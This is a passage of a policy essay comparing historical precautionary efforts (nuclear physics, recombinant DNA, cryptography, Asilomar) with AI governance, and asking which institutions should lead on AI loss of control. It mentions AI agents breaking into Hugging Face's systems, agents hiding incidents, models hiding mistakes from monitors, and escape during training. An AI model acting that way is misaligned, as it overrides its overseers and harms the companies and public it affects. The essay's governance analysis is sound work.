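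The brief does discuss civil liability as a way to make those responsible for unsafe activity pay some of its costs. It lists three difficulties: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one company to pay. The first two seem manageable in a case like Hugging Face's, where both companies are known and investigators have reconstructed the events, and courts already deal with similar questions about other products. The third is much harder, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful only up to the amount it could lose, and after a strict loss of control there might be no court to hear the case. Liability is therefore better suited to the incidents that have already happened than to the ones the panel fears most.

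Kapoor and Narayanan had looked for a middle ground a week before the brief came out. By their account, the AI safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, which it expects to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, while the cybersecurity community took a different view. Given the three conditions, both sides could be right, because better security would change the environment and better alignment would change the goal. A company liable for damage has an incentive to pay for both.

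The evidence on the panel's openness is mixed. The panel promises to keep earlier versions of the brief available beside later ones, so outsiders can see what it changes. But neither the press release nor the panel's summary of the brief mentions whether any of the 40 members disagreed, although recording scientific disagreement is part of the panel's mandate. McAllester's dissent from the AAAI panel's message in 2009 became known only because other people asked him about it. It would be surprising if all 40 members held the same view when there are critics outside the panel as well informed as Tucker and his colleagues.

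### The call for a global framework

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 November Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on governments to start discussing a framework for managing the risks of AI. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise carry these out. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, and to be more open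 about serious incidents and near misses.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the makers of AI must be accountable. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel had studied nearly the same industries for their technical safeguards, but Guterres drew from them the lesson about accountability that Tucker and his colleagues had wanted.

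Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its own access to the company's models in an emergency. The switch would help a country whose services depended on a faulty model, but it would not stop an agent that broke in from outside, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

The panel's second brief, published the day before the summit, covered how countries can develop their own AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that countries can avoid many of the risks by building narrow systems or adapting openly available ones. The change of subject reflects the panel's broad mandate. Many of the governments it serves have more immediate problems than loss of control, and 40 part-time experts cannot follow every new incident.

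A year is very little time for the UN. The resolution that created the panel came eleven months after the Global Digital Compact, and the panel's first report took another ten, even though the panel has no power over anyone. The proposed framework would require much more of governments and companies, including independent oversight of the most advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

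## What the cases share and who should lead

A global framework for AI would need someone to do the scientific work and someone to make companies act on it. The seven efforts above give some evidence about which institutions can do either job. The table below gives the biologists two rows because recombinant DNA and mirror life differ in almost every column. For the AI efforts, lead time is counted up to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. People contained that loss of control, and nobody knows how long remains before a strict loss of control, if it ever comes.

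| Effort | Lead time | Who led | Power over the work | What they produced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 1934–45 | 11 years from the patent, 5 from the control of papers | Szilard, then a committee under the National Academy's research council | None, until journal editors agreed to hold papers | A patent, control of publications, a letter, the Franck Report | The control of papers held; America built and used the bomb |
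| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Months | Molecular biologists, then the NIH | Grants | A moratorium and laboratory rules | Scientists complied; the danger proved small |
| Mirror life, 2024– | Probably 10 to 30 years or more | Scientists from several fields, with a nonprofit | None, though funders can refuse money | A warning and funders' refusals | No group is known to be trying; no ban |
| Cryptographers, 2006– | 20 years so far | Academic cryptographers and NIST | Government can bind its own agencies | Three encryption standards | Replacement began before the danger arrived |
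| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 17 years | A professional society | None | A short interim report; later, AI100 | Little follow-up on control |
| Puerto Rico, Asilomar and IEEE, 2015–19 | 11 years | A nonprofit and an engineers' society | Small grants | Research projects, principles, guidelines | The subject became respectable; companies changed little |
| OpenAI and its rivals, 2023– | 3 years | Companies | Complete, over their own models | Alignment research, safety cases, short pauses | OpenAI dissolved its team; pauses followed incidents |
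| UN panel, 2026– | None for the first incidents | Scientists whom the UN appointed | None | A report and two briefs | Calls for a framework; no agreement yet |

Lead time explains little of the difference in results. The biologists of 1974 produced rules that scientists followed, despite having only months to prepare, while AAAI's panel had 17 years and produced a summary. Control over the work did not guarantee success either, since OpenAI controlled its own models and still disbanded the team meant to align their successors.

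### Scoring the efforts on Berger's features

Six features made preparation for AI look unpromising to Berger. Grace has assessed recombinant DNA against them, and AI Impacts has assessed Szilard's case. The scores below start from those assessments, and the other efforts are scored more roughly using the same definitions. "Yes" means the discouraging feature was present and counts as one, and "partly" counts as a half. Szilard's patent and the control of fission papers have separate rows because the patent failed but the control of papers largely worked.

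| Effort | Novel danger | Few eminent scientists worried | Complex forecast | Narrow solution | Little feedback | 15 years early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 5 |
| Control of fission papers, 1940 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 3½ |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 2½ |
| Mirror life | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
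| Cryptographers | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | 1½ |
| AAAI panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Puerto Rico, Asilomar and IEEE | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| OpenAI and its rivals | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 3 |
| UN panel | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | 1½ |

Several of these scores are debatable. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the physicists of 1939 and 1940 were still acting fifteen years ahead. That seems too generous, because Szilard wanted to keep the results from Germany in a war that was coming or under way. For recombinant DNA, Grace judged that feedback was hard to get safely, since nobody can recall an escaped organism. A score of "partly" is fairer, because researchers could test weakened strains and the NIH could relax its rules as results came in. Grace also thought the danger less novel than that from AI,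 because biologists already knew about mutant organisms and species that people had carried to new continents.

Mirror life gets "partly" for early action because estimates of how far off it is start at ten years. The AAAI panel gets "no" for a narrow solution because its main proposal, better verification, would also improve ordinary software. AI companies can get some feedback by testing their current models, but the results may not hold for later ones.

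None of the clear successes had most of the features. The control of papers scores 3½, the laboratory rules 2½ and the new encryption 1½. The mirror life case scores 4 and has gone well so far, but scientists have mostly given up something that nobody can do yet. The meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar score 5 and were a partial success, in that they helped make safety research respectable.

This gives Berger's pessimism only a little support, because the efforts are few and well known, and nothing justifies weighting the six features equally. If AI Impacts is right about early action in 1940, the score for the control of papers rises to at least 4 and the case becomes a counterexample, although historians still disagree about how much controlling papers slowed Germany.

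The scores for AI have also improved, falling from 5 in 2009 to 3 or less for the recent efforts. Much of this improvement came with the passage of time, because more scientists are worried and researchers have systems to test now that the danger is closer. Its closeness also leaves them less time to use these advantages.

### Precision, tests and binding rules

The most successful groups knew exactly what they feared. Cryptographers knew which codes would fail, and the biologists of 1974 could name the experiments they wanted to stop. A correct forecast is less useful if it leaves out how the danger will come about. MIRI credits Szilard with several correct predictions about nuclear weapons, but in 1934 he could not say which element would sustain a chain reaction.

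Loss of control is even more vaguely defined. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, applies the term to any system that departs from rules its designers set. The Singapore research agenda applies it only to systems that escape human control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face incident fits the Senate definition but not the Singapore one. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition, people may raise false alarms over minor events and miss the early signs of serious ones.

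Tests of a defence can also mislead. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s were a much simpler safeguard than anything that restrains an AI agent, yet Grace reports that they turned out hardier than their designers believed. She also shows why a moderately good safeguard may be nearly worthless against an extreme danger. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only extend the average wait from one month to two. Similarly, a company that halves the rate at which its agents break out reduces the harm from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but only postpones a strict loss of control.

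In each of the three successes, somebody controlled something the researchers needed. Editors controlled journal space, the NIH controlled grants, and the American government could require its agencies to use the new encryption. The people who raised the alarm did not enforce the rules themselves. Szilard needed Breit and the editors, Berg's committee needed the NIH, and the response to Shor's discovery depended on NIST.

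Formal power is not always necessary. No one enforced the 1974 moratorium, though several other pressures supported it. Grace recounts that on the last night of the 1975 conference a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their organisms hurt anyone. The talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. The field was also small, and the virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the few people in it could keep the work more or less under control. He finds it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

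Commercial interest does not always make rules harder to impose. According to Grace, biotechnology companies had strong incentives to obey the NIH guidelines and more money to spend on safety, and they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the biotechnology industry around Boston, finds that academics resented local laws on recombinant DNA, while companies and their investors welcomed the predictability the laws gave them. The number of such laws grew even as worry about the hazards faded.

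AI companies might likewise accept clear rules on testing or security. A rule that slows development is harder to accept, because it can determine which company leads. Laboratory containment cost biotechnology companies money but seldom determined which of them reached the market first.

### The quarrel over self-regulation

Both supporters and opponents of letting scientists lead usually cite the 1975 conference. The historian Luis Campos, in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, says people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, or as an elitist meeting that shut other people out.

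Berg and Baltimore, who organised the conference, told Grace that it succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same method would not suit a subject such as stem cell research, where the dispute is about values. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) also defends self-regulation, but as a first step that, together with public deliberation, can lead to proper regulation.

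The best-known critics, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, argue in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists reduce a public question to the risks they know best, then treat anyone who raises other matters as ignorant of the science. The scientists of 1975 concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory. They did not consider deliberate release because they felt unable to assess its risks. Genetically modified crops later set off a dispute over deliberate release, with boycotts, lawsuits and a case at the World Trade Organization. The critics also quote Senator Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy and "were making it in private".

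Hurlbut returned to the subject in a fiftieth-anniversary essay in *Science*, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts. He grants that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while, but thinks it has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

Some of the original organisers came to share part of this criticism. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe a meeting in 2000 at which many of them joined philosophers, lawyers and officials to ask whether the model still worked. They concluded that it did not, because opinion about biotechnology had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Both conditions apply to AI. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore tried the method again, joining others in calling for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome, but three years later He Jiankui edited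 human embryos.

The critics are right that technical knowledge gives nobody the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. They are less helpful on how to measure that risk. A public assembly can decide that a one in a thousand chance of disaster is too high, but it cannot establish whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten. Scientists can investigate whether a model hides its mistakes from its monitors, which is the kind of question Berg thought they could settle, while how reliable the monitors must be before a company may release the model is a political question.

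The experts' judgement also needs checking, because they may be biased about their own work. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had phoned Berg to object, described a "shade" that comes over a researcher's eyes. He thought he would probably have explained his worry away if it had threatened his own research.

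### Seven candidates

An institution that leads on the control problem needs enough technical knowledge to test current models, and independence from both the companies and the politicians in office. It also needs the authority to make a company change its plans, the ability to survive the loss of a donor or a change of government, and enough public legitimacy for people to accept its decisions. These ratings are approximate.

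| Body | Technical knowledge | Independence | Authority | Staying power | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society | High | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| National academy | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Intergovernmental panel | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Government institute | High | Medium | Depends on the law | Medium | High |
| Standards body | Medium | Medium | Depends on the law | High | Medium |
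| Company | High | Low | High, over its own systems | Medium | Low |
| Independent nonprofit | High in a few cases | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A professional society's best claim to lead is that its members understand the subject and that it will still exist in fifty years. It can also survey a whole field, as AAAI did in 2025. But many AI researchers work for the companies whose conduct is in question, and societies tend to play down disagreement among their members. In 2009 AAAI's chairs left out the reasons for McAllester's dissent. In 1975, by Grace's account, the organisers of the biologists' meeting would not publish a dissenting working group's view at length beside their own. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspected they feared that visible disagreement would lead outsiders to take control.

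The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a society devoted to the subject itself. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, with Stuart Russell as its president. It can bring in lawyers and social scientists, whose absence the director of Villa Serbelloni regretted in 1972. But it has no more power over companies than AAAI has, and a much shorter record. Its members also already think the subject is important, so its conclusions may persuade sceptics less than AAAI's would.

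National academies have a better record than the societies. The American academy's research council provided the committee that controlled fission papers in 1940, and the academy backed the call for a moratorium in 1974. Its president, Neil Shubin, says that the academies have played a leading role whenever a breakthrough technology has emerged. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha object to that kind of appeal to past success. They think that the academies, in planning for gene editing, misremembered how long it had taken to win public trust after 1975 and gave the public too small a role.

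The academies' work on AI has so far dealt mostly with subjects other than loss of control. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their main work as of September: a 2024 expert group on using AI responsibly in research, reports in 2025 on jobs and on biotechnology, and a rapid consultation in 2026 on cybersecurity. None of these is a study of loss of control, although the cybersecurity work comes close. The list gives only highlights, so the academies may have done smaller work on the subject. A full study of loss of control would fit their role well, and the cybersecurity consultation suggests that it need not take years.

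An intergovernmental panel can speak to countries that have no AI companies of their own but would suffer from a failure. Jasanoff and Hurlbut have called for new global institutions that bring more varied views into decisions about technology. The UN panel partly meets that call, since its members come from many countries but are all experts. Its weakness is its limited access to information. It learned about the Hugging Face incident from what companies and METR chose to disclose. Tucker and his colleagues also complain that the panel's own workings are opaque.

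### Government institutes and their limits

Government institutes can combine knowledge of the models with a connection to elected officials. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science department, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it highly effective. Since November 2023 it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and it has recruited skilled people into government even though companies pay more. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

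According to the same article, the institute's main weakness is that it cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, and its access has been under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies may be more open with an institute that cannot punish them, but they can also refuse it access.

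Early access to a few companies' models is also less useful because open models, which anyone can download, soon catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. When the institute finds a dangerous ability in a company's new model, governments may therefore have only about half a year before other people can run a comparable model on their own computers, where no company can switch it off.

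In the United States, the worry is about politicians as much as companies. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses new models. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Other scientists cannot check an institute's work if it does not publish, however good its tests are.

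The American testing arrangements are voluntary too. The government asks companies for previews of powerful models before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August. A month later the White House had not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what the tests were meant to find or what would happen to a model that failed.

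### Standards bodies, companies and nonprofits

A standards body is the best choice to lead once people know what works, because it can turn that knowledge into requirements that an assessor can check. Industry may welcome the predictability of clear requirements, as the Boston biotechnology companies did. The requirements need to be more precise than the Asilomar AI principles of 2017, which recommend a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers. Blue and Hogan ask what would count as healthy. But a standards body cannot write precise requirements for a problem that nobody has solved. It could begin with the parts that engineers already understand, such as isolating a model from the internet during training or keeping records of what an agent does.

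Companies know the most about the systems and are the only ones who control them directly. Amodei makes the best case for companies leading, arguing that a careful leader can raise its rivals' standards. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that weak corporate accountability hides failures that are squarely the developer's responsibility. She notes that some of the recent hacking incidents became public only because companies reported themselves. That counts in those companies' favour, but it also means that nobody else would have known without their reports.

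Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once it promised commercial products. He advises publicly funded scientists to ally with the public early, before companies have a stake in the research. AAAI could have tried this in 2009, when universities still did much of the leading work on AI. Scientists can no longer do so for the most capable models, so any leader has to be able to deal with companies that already have a great deal to lose.

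Nonprofits can start work without waiting for permission. The Future of Life Institute funded safety research when most governments ignored the subject, and METR has examined companies' risk reports more closely than any public authority is known to have done. But a nonprofit is unelected and answers to its donors and board, whatever policies it supports. Blue and Hogan accuse the Future of Life Institute of using its Asilomar meeting to promote longtermism, a concern with the distant future, and to strengthen industry's hold on regulation. The accusation about industry fits the voluntary principles better than the institute's later calls for a pause and a prohibition, which would have cost the leading companies a lot.

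### Three state laws

Three American states have begun to divide these duties by law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the rules in California and New York. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish their frameworks, but have 72 hours to report an incident, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

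Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will be the first state law to require an independent audit of large frontier developers every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Together these laws make the developer responsible for describing and managing its risks, the auditor for checking that work, and the state for receiving reports and punishing failures. This division is sensible because the developer knows the most about the risks but also has the strongest reason to be optimistic about them. The laws also give auditors a legal role, whereas METR has had to rely on invitations.

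The penalties are small, however. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York covers, and trivial for the largest. A 72-hour deadline helps only once a company has noticed the incident, which may take a while if an agent has tried to hide it. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass. To judge whether the safeguards would contain a capable agent, auditors need methods that researchers have not yet developed.

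### Ways of dividing the work

Most serious proposals divide the work instead of choosing one leader, but they do so in different ways. The 2017 article on genome editing divides it over time. Scientists restrain themselves when a danger first appears, the public then discusses it, and regulation follows. Recombinant DNA policy partly followed this sequence, although Congress never passed a law. The sequence works if the stages come quickly enough. AI researchers first discussed safeguards at Villa Serbelloni in 1972, but the first of the three state laws did not take effect until 2026.

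Stix and colleagues add the organisations that use AI systems, a group the other schemes tend to overlook. Because nobody understands a model's abilities and tendencies well enough, they recommend managing the setting in which it is used, the tools and resources it can reach, and its permissions. They also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out. The organisation using the model controls much of this. A bank, for example, can let an agent read accounts without letting it move money, whatever the developer recommends. Such limits could prevent many smaller losses of control, but they would do little about a model that escapes while its developer is still training it, as happened in 2026.

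Al-Sayed divides the work between companies and governments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. People often compare it to the centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Those centres sent messages about weapons that the governments owned. Private companies hold the information about AI, so a government can pass on only what its companies have told it. Al-Sayed concludes that the channel would be pointless without domestic regulation. Her reasoning also applies to the UN panel and any future global framework, since both depend on national laws that make companies report.

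The strengths of the seven candidates suggest a similar arrangement. Companies would test their models and report the results, and independent auditors would check the reports. A government institute with a legal right of access would run its own tests and could order a delay. Legislators would decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a choice on behalf of the public. Standards bodies would write down the methods that prove effective, and the UN panel would compare incidents across countries. Academies and professional societies would review the tests and publish dissenting views, which they can do without power over companies.

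The government institute has the central role in this arrangement, but it is the part furthest from being in place. Britain's institute has the skill but no right of access, and the American one has lost some of its independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's evidence suggests that a good institute can be built within three years. Legislators will decide whether it gets legal powers, and critics of Amodei's proposals would have less reason to suspect regulatory capture if a company had not drafted those powers.

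Work divided among institutions can also fail when one hands over to the next. In 1941 the British report on the atomic bomb got no further than Lyman Briggs until Mark Oliphant came to ask about it. An auditor's warning about an AI model could stall in the same way if it goes to a single official. Sending it to the institute, the legislature and at least one scientific body at the same time would make that less likely, but it would also increase the risk that a company's secrets leak.
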